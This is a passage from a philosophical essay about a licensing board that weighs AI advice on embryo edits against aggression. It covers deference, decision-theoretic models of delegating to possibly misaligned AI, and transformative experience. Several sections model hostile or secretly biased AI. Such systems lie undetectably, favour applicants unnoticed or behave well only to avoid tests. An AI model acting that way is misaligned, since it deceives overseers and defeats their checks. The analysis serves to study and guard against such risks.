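A board with good evidence about an adviser would still have to decide how to use the advice. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares two answers. Under what he calls AI preemptionism, the output of a recognised authority should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. Under the total-evidence view, which he prefers, the user should weigh the output alongside their other reasons. His examples come mainly from medicine and finance, where later events often show who was right.

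The case for replacing a board member's judgement with an adviser's is arithmetic. Suppose the adviser is right in 90% of cases and the board member in 70%, with independent errors. They disagree in 34% of cases, and the adviser is right in 79% of those. If she always follows the adviser, she is right 90% of the time. If she follows it in only half of their disagreements, her accuracy falls to 80%.

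But a member who weighed all her evidence correctly would also follow the adviser in these disagreements, though with less confidence than when they agreed. The two views lead to different decisions when she knows something the adviser missed. Suppose she initially thinks granting and refusing the licence are equally likely to be right. The adviser then recommends granting it, which moves the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of granting. She then notices the footnote about the trial's failure to count unreported assaults. If she thinks such a flaw is 12 times as likely in an application that deserves refusal as in one that doesn't, the odds become 12 to 9 in favour of refusing. Under preemptionism, she would set the footnote aside and still favour granting the licence.

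If all nine board members replaced their own reasons with the system's advice, their nine votes would contain only one judgement, and a unanimous decision would look much better supported than it was. Lange worries that opacity makes this worse, because users may assume that a successful system has already taken into account whatever they know. He adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt and often give a verdict without reasons. That is truer of a program that reads X-rays than of a language model, which can at least express doubt and offer reasons.

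Lange turns the total-evidence view into a rule. Users should withhold or revisit deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Otherwise they should defer. This brings his rule closer to replacement than his definition suggests, because a user who finds none of these four problems adopts the output without further weighing.

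The board would seldom reach that point. Nobody has validated a model on the ethics of editing aggression out of embryos, and irrelevant emotional details have shifted models' moral judgements even in fairly clear cases. Thoughtful people disagree about the edit, although the board might not know which of them are as reliable as the adviser. Members will often have noticed something that might have influenced the adviser's answer. Lange thinks few current AI systems meet his requirements. His closest examples include narrow medical-imaging systems that have been through rigorous clinical validation.

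The total-evidence view also demands a lot of the people who use it. To give the advice the right weight, the member with the footnote needs to know how reliable the adviser is, and the 90% in the example was invented. She also needs to know whether the advice already took the footnote into account, so that she doesn't count the same fact twice. Lange suggests prompting the system for an updated assessment, but models often change their moral answers under pressure that contains no argument, so a changed recommendation might only be a response to her pushing. And she has to keep reading applications closely enough to notice footnotes, which takes up much of the time the adviser saves.

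### An adviser that asks questions

Rodríguez-López and Rueda defend the idea of moral expertise against several objections. They answer the objection that ethics lacks objective truths by arguing that people recognise expertise in film criticism and genetic counselling, which also depend on value judgements. They also argue that disagreement among experts in ethics doesn't rule out expertise, since these experts often reach the same conclusion from different theories, and patients who receive conflicting diagnoses don't conclude that doctors lack expertise. Finally, they consider consulting an expert compatible with autonomy, since people can decide whom to consult and whether to follow the advice.

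They then argue that an AI system could be a moral expert. Their example is SocrAI, a Socratic assistant of the kind described earlier that would also supply facts and clarify concepts. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers designed it on paper. Rodríguez-López and Rueda prefer it to earlier proposals for AI advisers because those made the user too passive, and they say that uncritical deference even to the best system would be undesirable. SocrAI issues no verdicts for a user to defer to, so their argument supports a machine that helps the board think but gives little support to one that tells the board how to vote.

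They also compare such an assistant to a satellite navigation system, which people happily use to reach a holiday destination. Unlike a driver who ends up in the wrong place, however, the board might never discover that it had licensed the wrong edit.

Wood and Rebera, who write mainly about the armed forces, are more suspicious of opaque systems. Their overall thesis is that people with good character and judgement can reduce the dangers of such systems, but they would not deploy one by default, other things being equal. They think people should use a deterministic system or act themselves unless the opaque one clearly improves outcomes, streamlines processes or requires fewer inputs for the same output.

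They treat judgement as a resource that runs out. A commander facing attacks on several fronts may reasonably let an opaque system intercept missiles if she would otherwise be too exhausted to make her other decisions well. She should first look for transparent systems or capable subordinates, and she shouldn't use any system unless she has some understanding of how it might fail. A licensing board is rarely in her position, because it can postpone a hearing, and if 5,000 applications arrive at once, the government can appoint more members.

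Their exceptions are too generous for embryo editing, because a system that gave bad moral advice quickly would still streamline the process. One of their supporting arguments is also weak. They claim that people notice morally important details in ways that nobody can codify. For instance, a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss the significance of his being in the bath. If this ability could be codified, they argue, engineers would probably have coded it into machines. But developers don't write a language model's abilities as rules, so a model might be able to acquire this one even if nobody can codify it. The default still stands, because it rests on the difficulty of predicting and controlling opaque systems.

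If developers built SocrAI from a language model, it would be opaque too, and the presumption against opaque systems would apply to it. But a board can judge a question on its merits, which it can't do with a bare verdict, and it loses almost nothing by ignoring a silly one. That presumption should therefore be much stronger for advisers that recommend a vote than for those that only ask questions, although a clever choice of questions can still steer a discussion.

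### Advice with neither reasons nor a record

To separate the objection to deference from the objection to opacity, imagine an adviser that never gives reasons. Over several decades, nearly everyone eventually came to agree about 50 disputed licences. The adviser had recommended the accepted answer in 49 of those disputes, while the board had voted for it in 30. Members who followed this adviser would still lack moral understanding, and they should keep trying to work out why it was right. But a member who overruled it on a similar question just to make the decision her own would be risking a child's future. Hills and Knutzen identify a real drawback of deference, but here it is too small to justify refusing to defer.

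If there is no record but members are given reasons they can follow and test, they can accept or reject those reasons for themselves, so the objection to deference hardly applies.

When an adviser has neither, Enoch's argument no longer supports following its advice. The members cannot say that doing so lowers the risk of wrongdoing, because they have no idea how often the adviser is wrong. The serious objection is to deference under these conditions, whether the adviser is an AI system or a human stranger who hands the board a slip of paper saying "grant".

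Current language models offer reasons but have no track record on questions like the anti-aggression edit. The board could therefore have its staff remove the recommendation from the adviser's report and pass on only the considerations, with the strongest case against each. Members would still need to look for considerations the report left out.

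## How much hidden disagreement in values can delegation tolerate?

People often delegate to others who don't quite share their aims. Savers use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and patients rely on doctors who give their case less time than they would like, because these experts know more than they do. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when it makes sense to delegate in this way to an AI system whose values and abilities are uncertain. On their account, the licensing board could reasonably let a system decide one sort of application without letting it decide everything.

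### The model

A principal has a decision to make and may delegate it to an agent. Whether she should depends on the agent's alignment, accuracy and reach, and she is uncertain about all three. Accuracy is how well the agent's beliefs fit the truth, and reach is the range of actions and problems open to it, which may exceed her own.

A state, written ω, is one way things might be, including what the agent believes. The principal gives each state a probability, π(ω), and the agent has its own probabilities, P_ω, which may vary with the state. Each option O has a value to the principal in each state. Its expected value, E_π[O], is the average of these values weighted by π, and E_ω[O] is the same average weighted by P_ω. The principal takes the option with the highest E_π if she decides for herself, and an agent that shares her values takes the one with the highest E_ω if she delegates to it.

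Herrmann and colleagues give an example with two states, a and b, which the principal thinks equally likely. Option 1 yields 1 in state a and −1 in state b, and option 2 does the reverse. If she chooses alone, either option has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The agent is better informed. In state a, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to a, so it expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from option 1 and −0.6 from option 2. In state b, it assigns 0.9 to b, so it expects −0.8 from option 1 and 0.8 from option 2. In each state it therefore picks the option that yields 1, so delegating has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The principal can work this out without knowing which option the agent will pick.

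### Total trust

That example involves a single decision. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, consider when someone should hand over every decision, which they compare to granting power of attorney. They prove that a principal should be willing to do this, with an agent that shares her values, exactly when she totally trusts it. Total trust means that for any quantity X and any number t:

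E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

Here E(X) is the agent's estimate of X, whatever it turns out to be, and the vertical bar means "given that". So if the principal learned that the agent's estimate was at least t, her own estimate would also be at least t.

An example illustrates part of the proof. Suppose the board would expect an edit to prevent only 80 assaults even after learning that the system's estimate was at least 100. The alternative is a policing programme certain to prevent just under 100. The system chooses the edit whenever its estimate is 100 or more, and in those cases the board expects the edit to prevent nearly 20 fewer assaults than the programme would. In all other cases the system chooses the programme, which the board could have chosen itself, so the board should not delegate this decision.

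Total trust doesn't require the principal to copy the agent's opinions. In one of Dorst and colleagues' cases, the expert is 90% confident of state a if a is actual, and 80% confident of b if b is. Someone who learned that the expert was 90% confident of a could infer that a was true, so she would be more confident than the expert. But she should still let the expert decide rather than rely on her original 50–50 guess, because the expert's opinion is closer to the truth in both states. She shouldn't defer in this way to an expert who was always 80% confident of the wrong state, since that expert would pick the losing bet every time.

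This condition is demanding because X can be anything. Dorst and colleagues point out that we trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether last weekend's bananas are still edible. The board might trust a system's estimate of how many embryos will be mosaic, but not its estimate of how lonely the children will be.

### When the agent has other values

For agents with different values, Herrmann and colleagues prove a stricter result. Let u be the principal's values and V_ω the agent's, and let [ω] stand for all the states in which the agent has the same beliefs and values as it has in ω. The principal should be willing to delegate every decision if and only if, for any two acts f and g and every state ω:

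if E_π[u(f) | [ω]] > E_π[u(g) | [ω]], then E_ω[V_ω(f)] > E_ω[V_ω(g)]

In words, if she learned exactly what the agent believed and valued, the agent would already share every strict preference she then had. Herrmann and colleagues call this near-perfect alignment. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and values, and that acts can be combined freely, so that she could face a choice between two acts that differ only in the states where she and the agent disagree. If the system matches the board in everything except that it gives no weight to a slight loss of assertiveness, then some possible choice depends only on that loss, and the board should make that choice itself.

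The condition must hold for every imaginable decision, so a single one on which delegating would lose the board a penny breaks it as surely as one that would lead to a thousand deaths. This makes the result less alarming than it sounds. The theorem is a good reason not to sign over all future decisions on the assumption that this could never turn out worse. But the board can't use it to work out how much harm a misaligned system would do on the applications that actually arrive.

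Hidden disagreement can do enormous harm if the system is powerful enough. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who compare a system's values with human ones before deploying it. In their simplest example, the system controls two railway switches, which can leave two trains in four arrangements. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. The system agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. It would pass any test that tolerated disagreement about one arrangement in four, and with enough power over the switches it would crash the trains. Twenty switches have over a million arrangements, and disagreement about just one could be enough to cause a crash.

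A system can also value everything people value and still weigh those things differently. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. Depending on its exact values, it might give up satisfaction altogether to serve more meals. A system that valued both public safety and children's assertiveness could likewise design an edit that left children safe but helpless.

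As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, these results show that catastrophe is possible, not that it is likely. The results also describe what happens as the system's power to bring about whatever it ranks highest grows without limit. A system that can only approve or reject applications written by other people cannot search for the one outcome that it badly overvalues.

### Limiting the task

Delegation requires much less agreement when the task is narrow. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a principal who will only ever face bets on rain. Each bet costs x and pays 1 if it rains. She thinks rain has a 50% chance. The agent's estimate will be either 60% or 40%, and she is sure that it is underconfident, that it will rain if the estimate is 60% and that it will stay dry if the estimate is 40%. At a price of 0.45, she would buy the bet herself and expect to gain 0.05. The agent would buy only when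 its estimate was 60%, so she expects to gain 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 by delegating. Delegating is not worse at any price, even though she and the agent can still disagree. If the price were 0.90 and she learned that the agent's estimate was 60%, she would want to buy and the agent would refuse.

This example is about beliefs, but the point also applies to values. A system's secret bias towards one company does no damage when the system judges applications in which that company has no interest.

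Another way to limit delegation is to cap the number of people an agent can affect. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a hospital consulting an AI that knows the truth but may be either helpful or hostile. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and the hospital chooses which facts about patients the AI may use. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the hospital reveals a trait that 40% of patients have. At best, the trait marks exactly the patients in need and a helpful AI reports this. But a hostile AI could claim that nobody with the trait needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the known total, so the hospital can't detect the lie. It then treats the 60% of patients without the trait, none of whom needs it.

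If the hospital instead reveals a trait that just under 20% of patients have, a hostile AI can cause at most that share to be treated wrongly. With these figures, the best policy in Fudenberg and Liang's analysis is for the hospital to use the AI fully if the chance that it is hostile is below a third, restrict it to the 20% if the chance is between a third and a half, and ignore it if the chance is higher. The board could similarly let a system grant no more than ten licences a year. That would limit the benefits as well as the damage in a bad year, so a cap can't by itself make a system worth using if its average licence does more harm than good.

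### How reach helps and harms

Greater reach changes which decisions an agent faces. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice might come across any of three boxes and must decide whether to open the one she gets. Bob shares her beliefs and values but might also come across two better boxes that she can't. By my arithmetic, Alice can expect 0.67 per box and Bob 1.9, so she should let him play for her even if he charges 1 each time. Herrmann and colleagues add that Alice could gain from an agent who was trying to hurt her, provided his worst option was better for her than her best one.

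Reach can just as easily make things worse. Herrmann and colleagues mention sophisticated manipulation and high-stakes automated negotiations as situations that an AI system might get into and a person would not. A board that only judges applications can approve a bad edit, but an AI system that also designs edits, persuades parents and negotiates with clinics abroad could spread one through several countries before the board next met.

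### How a hidden bias uses up an advantage

In most real delegation, the agent is better informed but may be biased. In another example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice would open it, because its expected value is 2. Bob gets a hint that rules out one of the two values the box doesn't contain. If he shared Alice's values, the hint would make delegating to him worth 2.33. But he either overvalues every opened box by 4 or undervalues it by 3, and Alice can't tell which. If he overvalues them, he opens the box whatever the hint, so delegating is worth 2. If he undervalues them, he leaves some boxes shut that are worth opening, and delegating is worth 1.83. If the two biases are equally likely, delegating is worth 1.92 on average, which is less than 2, so Alice should decide for herself.

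A companion example, in which Alice pays Bob a $50 fee and supposedly profits from his caution, doesn't work because she would do better to leave the box shut. That would cost her nothing, while delegating costs her about $2 on average even if she pays only when he opens the box, and about $27 if she pays every time. Herrmann and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they use a score that combines gains, losses and mistakes, but plain expected value is a safer guide.

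An invented case shows how the same reasoning applies to the board. Suppose the edit is equally likely to be good, worth +10, or bad, worth −40, and refusing it is worth 0. Board members judge correctly 70% of the time. Following their own judgement would be worth 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 40 = −2.5, so they do better to refuse every time. An aligned system is right 90% of the time, so following it is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 40 = 2.5. A misaligned system approves everything, so following it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15.

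Let m be the chance that the system is misaligned. Delegating beats refusing if:

(1 − m) × 2.5 − m × 15 > 0

This holds if m is below 2.5 ÷ 17.5, or about 14%. More generally, the limit is (A − H) ÷ (A − M), where A is the value of an aligned system, M is the value of a misaligned one, and H is the value of the best the board can do without either. The table applies this formula to some variations, whose numbers are also invented.

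| Arrangement | Board alone (H) | Aligned system (A) | Misaligned system (M) | Highest tolerable chance of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System decides | 0 | 2.5 | −15 | 14% |
| System decides, bad edit costs 80 | 0 | 0.5 | −35 | 1.4% |
| System decides, with much wider reach | 0 | 10 | −150 | 6% |
| Board has a veto | 0 | 2.55 | −2.5 | 50% |
| Board has a veto, bad edit costs 80 | 0 | 1.95 | −8.5 | 19% |
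| Bad edit can be reversed at a cost of 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 50% |

Doubling the harm from a bad edit cuts the tolerable risk of misalignment to a tenth, because a misaligned system then does more damage and an aligned one, which is still wrong 10% of the time, is worth much less. If the harm were 90 or more, the board shouldn't follow the system even if it were certain the system was aligned. Wider reach makes an aligned system four times as valuable in this example, but it still lowers the tolerable risk because the possible damage grows faster.

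A misaligned system could be worse than one that approves everything. If it were right 90% of the time and approved exactly the edits it believed to be bad, it would be worth −17.5 and the limit would fall to 12.5%. It could also be harder to detect. An aligned system would approve about half the applications, so its chance of approving ten in a row would be about 1 in 1,000, and a system that approved everything would soon stand out. One that favoured a few applicants could go unnoticed for years.

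### Better tests

Suppose the board thinks there is a 25% chance that the system is misaligned. Delegating would then lose 1.9 per application on average, so the board shouldn't delegate. Now suppose the board has a test that aligned systems always pass and that 60% of misaligned ones fail. A system that passes has only a 12% chance of being misaligned, which is just within the limit of 14%. If the board delegates only after a pass, it can expect to gain about 0.4 per application instead of nothing. If a bad edit causes a loss of 80, the same test is nearly useless, because the board would need one that caught about 96% of misaligned systems.

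Fudenberg and Liang describe a proposal by Chen and colleagues for a different kind of test, in which the AI cannot tell whether a task is real or a test. If it remembers its past imperfectly and there are enough tests, a misaligned AI either reveals itself or behaves well to avoid detection. Like the sealed-advice trial, this test would help only if the board could recognise a bad answer.

Training the board to judge better, by contrast, lowers the limit, because the board then depends less on the system and has less reason to take the risk. If board members were right 85% of the time, their own judgement would be worth 1.25, and they should delegate only if the chance of misalignment was below about 7%.

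### A human veto

With a veto, an edit goes ahead only if both the system and the board approve it. This makes an aligned system slightly more valuable, because the benefit of the board catching some of its mistakes just outweighs the loss of the good edits that the board blocks in error. The veto helps more if the system is misaligned. Such a system approves everything, so the board in effect decides alone, and the loss is 2.5 per application instead of 15.

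These figures assume that board members make up their own minds and that their errors are independent of the system's. If members withheld half their objections because the system had recommended approval, the limit would fall from 50% to about 22%. If they withheld all of them, it would return to 14%.

### Reversible trials

In the last row of the table, the board can detect a bad edit early and undo it, which reduces the harm from 40 to 10. A misaligned system then does no net harm, because the good edits it approves make up for the bad ones. The board can also do well without the system, since its own judgement is now worth 2. So reversibility reduces what the board can gain by delegating, from 2.5 to 2, but greatly increases the risk it can accept.

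Reversibility also lets people learn. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating delegation as a series of trials, in which the principal sometimes decides and sometimes delegates, records the results and gradually favours whichever does better. In preliminary simulations, the method settled on the right policy provided that payoffs didn't vary too much. They add that this method teaches people less as the stakes rise. It would work badly for embryo editing, because the worst outcomes would be rare and huge and the results slow to arrive. It would work much better for a drug that teenagers could stop taking.

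Refusal is usually the reversible choice, an advantage the calculation so far leaves out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system is misaligned. Delegating now is then worth 0.75, which is better than never delegating. But suppose also that in five years better tests will show for certain whether the system is aligned. Waiting, and then using the system only if it is aligned, would be worth 2.25 minus whatever is lost through the delay. The board should therefore wait unless the delay loses more than 1.5, even though 10% is below the 14% limit. That limit applies only to a decision that the board must make now or never.

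### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that everyone has coherent preferences, meaning that they can rank any two acts and their rankings are consistent. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this rarely holds, and that AI systems built from neural networks may change their preferences with the context. They argue that their results are still informative, because if delegating everything is hard to justify with a transparent and rational agent, it must be harder with an opaque one. This is a good defence of their warning about universal delegation, but it doesn't support their more permissive claim that limited delegation can be worthwhile, which depends on how the agent will behave in the cases it meets. If irrelevant emotional details can shift an AI system's moral judgement, it may behave as an aligned system on one application and a misaligned one on the next, and no single value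 of m describes it.

The board's majority preferences may not form a consistent ranking for a system to be aligned with. Suppose the board has three members and can grant the licence unconditionally, grant it with conditions, or refuse it. The first member ranks the options in that order. The second prefers conditions, then refusal, then an unconditional grant. The third prefers refusal, then an unconditional grant, then conditions. A majority then prefers an unconditional grant to conditions, a majority prefers conditions to refusal, and a majority prefers refusal to an unconditional grant.

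Even one person may find that neither of two options is better and that they aren't equal. If a parent can't decide between a calmer child and a bolder one for this reason, a small cash payment for choosing one won't settle it, though it would if the options were equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that people have some reason to distrust an agent that never finds such choices hard. An agent that always ranks the options will pick one in these cases too, and the board may mistake an arbitrary choice for evidence that one option is better.

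The board also has to know the stakes, at least on average. Changing one invented number moved the limit from 14% to 1.4%. If the board thought a bad edit equally likely to do 40 or 80 units of harm, it could use the average of 60, which gives a limit of about 6%. But rare disasters can dominate an average. A 1% chance that a bad edit would do 10,000 units of harm adds 100 to its expected harm, and that alone would rule out following even the aligned system.

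People may also be wrong about m. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) studies how delegation goes wrong when people project human traits, or their own, onto an AI system. A board that put the chance of misalignment at 5% would expect to gain 1.6 per application by delegating, but if the real chance was 30%, it would lose 2.75. The same paper distinguishes choices that are biased relative to what would suit people on average from choices that don't fit the particular user. A system that matched the average citizen perfectly could still make the wrong choice for the family whose embryo is being discussed.

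Finally, the values of +10 and −40 assume a fixed standard for judging outcomes, but children edited to be less aggressive might grow up with a different standard.

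## What changes when the decision alters the people who will judge it?

Suppose the licensing board approves the edit, and 25 years later its staff interview the first edited adults. Nearly all of them say they are glad their parents chose it. The board could be wrong to count this as a success, because the edit changed how these people respond to provocation and probably also what they think of people who respond angrily. A man who has never felt much urge to hit back may find that urge childish in others. He might approve of the edit even if he had lost something valuable because of it.

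### What later approval can show

Approval is evidence that an edit was good only if people are more likely to approve of good edits than bad ones. An edit against a disease, for example, leaves people's standards unchanged. Suppose 90% of people would approve of it if it had been good for them, and 30% if it had been bad. A board that initially thought good and bad equally likely could be 75% confident that the edit was good after one person approved.

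Suppose the edit against aggression also makes people easier to please, so that 98% would approve of a good edit and 84% of a bad one. One person's approval would then raise the board's confidence that the edit is good only from 50% to 54%. One complaint would instead lower it to 11%, because a bad edit is eight times as likely to produce a complaint. The board should therefore give far more weight to the few edited people who regret the edit than to the many who are content.

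The board could distinguish these two cases with a few hundred interviews if it knew what approval rate to expect in each. To know that, it would have to know how far the edit had shifted people's standards, which it can't learn from the edited people's answers. A 90% approval rate could come from a good edit that left people as critical as anyone else, or from a bad one that made them uncritical.

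Unedited people are not neutral judges either. A board member who grew up fighting with her brothers may see courage in behaviour that an edited adult sees as bullying, and her standard comes from a temperament she was born with. Their disagreement doesn't show which of them is missing something.

An AI adviser may not be the neutral judge the board needs, even though the edit doesn't alter it directly. Its standard is hard to inspect and may change over time. Developers retrain these systems on what people write and how they rate answers, and edited people would supply a growing share of both. If developers scored a system on how satisfied people were with the results of its advice, training would favour advice that makes people easier to satisfy. Calmer citizens might also complain less about the system itself, so opposition to delegation could disappear without anyone having answered the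 opponents' arguments.

### Choosing to become someone else

The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied a similar difficulty in choices people make for themselves. *Becoming a Vampire* (2014) describes someone with a single chance to become a vampire. All her friends have already done it. They drink only animal blood, love their new lives and urge her to join them, but they say that a human can't understand what it is like. Paul thinks it would be suspect to rely on their word alone, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

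A transformative experience teaches people what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and changes what they care about. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, usually does only the first. Paul's more realistic examples do both, such as a man deaf from birth getting a cochlear implant or a couple having their first child. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) concludes that it isn't rational to choose to have a child, or to stay childless, based on what you think parenthood would be like for you.

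Many philosophers think this is too pessimistic. *Transformative Experience*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, collects their replies. Elizabeth Harman argues that people who have looked after a much younger sibling know something about being a parent. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe the experience. Looking seems rational. Their example works because enjoyment means much the same before and after looking. It would be less convincing if looking into the box also made people enjoy everything more.

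When a choice will change a person's preferences, Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of their past, present and future selves, with some weight for each. Suppose a hot-tempered man is considering a daily pill that dulls anger. He now rates life with the pill at 4 and life without it at 6. If he takes it, he will later rate life with it at 9. If he doesn't, he will still rate life without it at 6. With equal weights for his present and later selves, taking the pill scores 6.5 and refusing it scores 6, so he should take it. If his present self gets two thirds of the weight, taking the pill scores about 5.7, so he should refuse.

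Paul objects that this treats a person's future self like a third party. She also doubts that the ratings of such different selves can be compared. The second objection is especially serious here, because the pill may have led the man to answer 9 by improving his life or only by making him less demanding.

Paul suggests choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become. An adult can reasonably decide about a pill this way, but a licensing board that approved the edit out of curiosity would be experimenting on other people's children. The edited child also never had an earlier self who could accept or refuse the discovery. Evidence from other people is scarcer for the edit too. Sarah Moss argues that you can know your own chance of a good outcome from other people's results only if you can rule out that you belong to an exceptional group. The first edited children would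 belong to a group with no earlier members.

### Consent from people who do not exist yet

Doctors vaccinate newborns, who can't consent, so lack of consent alone cannot rule out the edit. Parents and doctors usually ask what the child would agree to if she could. This works badly when what they do to her changes what she would agree to.

Lawyers and policymakers could test many interventions by asking whether people end up better off in their own judgement. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) argues that this test may give no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. The same could be true of two sisters if one has the edit and is glad to be calm, while the other goes without it and is glad to have her temper.

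Jürgen Habermas makes a different objection in *The Future of Human Nature*. He argues that a person whose nature someone else has designed may be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the designer's equal. A child can't argue with her genes the way she can with her upbringing. He makes an exception for preventing grave diseases, because parents can presume that anyone would agree to it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites him among those who oppose heritable changes as a "tyranny" of the living over the unborn.

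His exception suggests a better test than later approval. An edit passes if the child would endorse it both by the standards she would have with it and by those she would have without it. An edit against a fatal childhood disease would almost certainly pass, because both the healthy adult and the dying child would be glad of it. The edit against aggression might fail, because the sister with a temper wouldn't want it. The test is demanding, but some cases remain difficult. A deaf man who has built his life in the Deaf community may not want to hear, while a hearing man may be horrified by the idea of going deaf.

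### Losing what only an ability can give

Nicholas Agar, who has doubts about moral bioenhancement, also argues against raising human abilities far beyond their normal range. He distinguishes the results of using an ability from the goods found in using it. A chess player may win prize money, but she also enjoys suddenly seeing a brilliant move. Someone with a radically enhanced mind might get more of the results but lose the goods that make human activities worthwhile to us now. New goods might replace them, but they would be good by the standards of enhanced people.

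Agar also thinks people can get the results of enhancement by other means. A pharaoh who wants a pyramid can strengthen his workers with drugs and artificial limbs, or buy machines to move the stone. Agar thinks the machines are obviously the better investment.

Agar criticizes radical enhancement, but an edit that lowers an ability could also remove goods of this kind. Forgiveness, for example, may require some resentment to overcome. If so, people who never resented anything might live peacefully without ever forgiving anyone, and they wouldn't think anything was missing.

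John Danaher interprets Agar's argument as one about moral uncertainty, which is doubt about what is right or valuable rather than about what will happen. He compares it to the choice between steak and chickpea curry for a diner who thinks eating meat is probably permissible but might be gravely wrong. The curry is morally safe either way, while the steak risks a serious wrong for a little more pleasure, so the diner should choose the curry. Similarly, people who keep their present abilities would keep the goods they know, while enhancement would risk those goods for others that may not be better.

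Danaher doesn't accept the argument, because he thinks leaving people as they are isn't as safe as choosing the curry. Machines that do people's work also take away the satisfaction of doing it well, and some people might need enhancement to keep up and hold on to that satisfaction. Declining to enhance people also leaves the dangers that worry Persson and Savulescu. Likewise, if the board refuses the licence, no child loses the capacity for anger, but some people may die in assaults that the edit would have prevented. Since either choice might be seriously wrong, moral uncertainty alone doesn't favour refusal.

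### The reversal test

People may also defend an ability just because they are used to it. Bostrom and Ord call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They describe a study in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who already had a very reliable supply, 60% preferred to keep it and 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58% preferred to keep their service and 6% chose the more reliable one.

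Bostrom and Ord propose a reversal test to detect this bias in ethics. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall, and that decreasing it would too, they have to explain why the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less. If they can't, they have reason to suspect bias. A quantity such as average intelligence could have many values, and only a few are likely to be better than the values just above and below them, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one of those few.

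Bostrom and Ord wrote mainly about raising intelligence, but their test also applies to lowering aggression. A board member who thinks the edit would make children too meek should say whether she would welcome an edit that made them slightly more aggressive. If she wouldn't, she needs a reason to think today's level of aggression is about right.

She could say that evolution set it, but Bostrom and Ord have a good reply. Evolution favours traits that spread genes, and these may have included a capacity for plunder and cruelty. Modern life also differs greatly from the conditions in which people evolved. She could point to the difficulties of making the change, but these are usually temporary, while the benefits might last. Uncertainty about the results isn't automatically a reason to refuse either, because they might be better than anyone expected.

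A more promising answer is that the best level of aggression for one child depends on everyone else's. A child much meeker than her classmates may get bullied, and one much fiercer may get expelled. So today's average could be best for any one child, even if a world where everyone was calmer would be better. This answer meets the test for a licence covering a few hundred children, but it would be much weaker against a programme that treated everybody.

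Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test takes account of the costs and risks of change. Imagine that a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and that a permanent gene therapy raises intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will end up more intelligent than they were originally. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to stop this. And Bostrom and Ord argue that if the increase is welcome then, it would also have been good without the poison.

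The same story works with a pollutant that makes everyone more aggressive. Many people would use a gene therapy to cancel its effect, and would not add more of the pollutant when it began to disappear. If so, they have a reason to favour a calmer population, and the board should take that reason seriously. This version is particularly useful here because the people in the story choose while the therapy and the pollutant still cancel out, so they judge by the standard they had at the start.

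The test has limits, some of which Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. It addresses only consequences, not whether anyone is entitled to make the change. It is less decisive about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. It also does not always expose bias. Michael Sandel thinks parents should be more open to whatever children they get. He seems to want them to have less control than they have now, so his view may pass the test.

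Bostrom and Ord also apply the test to the complaint about tyranny, asking whether it would be good for parents to have less influence over their children's traits if it would be bad for them to have more. This is a good question for someone who objects to the amount of control, but Habermas can answer that he objects to a kind of control to which the child has no chance to respond.

Changes to intelligence are also easier to judge than changes to motivation. More intelligent people may be better at working out whether greater intelligence did them good, so their approval is some evidence that it did. Calmer people may reason better too, if anger used to cloud their judgement. But they may also fail to see what purpose anger served, and we cannot assume that the improvement in their reasoning outweighs this loss.

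### Losses that people can still notice

The four proposals for the virologist who could make a lethal strain of smallpox differ in how easily she could object to them. If a government fits her DNA-making machine with blocking software, she finds out the first time the machine rejects an order. She can appeal, and an engineer can remove the block in minutes. If the government denies her a drug that would improve her work, she can compare herself with colleagues abroad who take it and campaign for a change in the law. If the government damages her memory for technical detail, she may struggle to follow a paper she wrote herself. She could sue, though a court might not be able to restore her memory.

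If the government changes a person's motives, she may have no complaint afterwards. Nobody should mind if she has lost only the wish to kill strangers. But a treatment might also make her less willing to defy a superior who orders dangerous work, and she wouldn't miss that willingness either. Persson and Savulescu mainly favour changing motives, the kind of change for which later approval is least informative.

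Some capacities therefore deserve more protection than others. Making a child more compliant, unlike making her shorter, would remove part of what she needs to object to the edit. Curiosity about what others have done to us, willingness to disobey and anger at injustice all help us discover and correct mistakes, including mistakes about these capacities. The company should have to show that its edit leaves them largely intact, using tests that the board writes down before any child is born. Fixing the tests in advance would stop the board's standard from changing unnoticed as the children grow up, though it would not make the standard correct.

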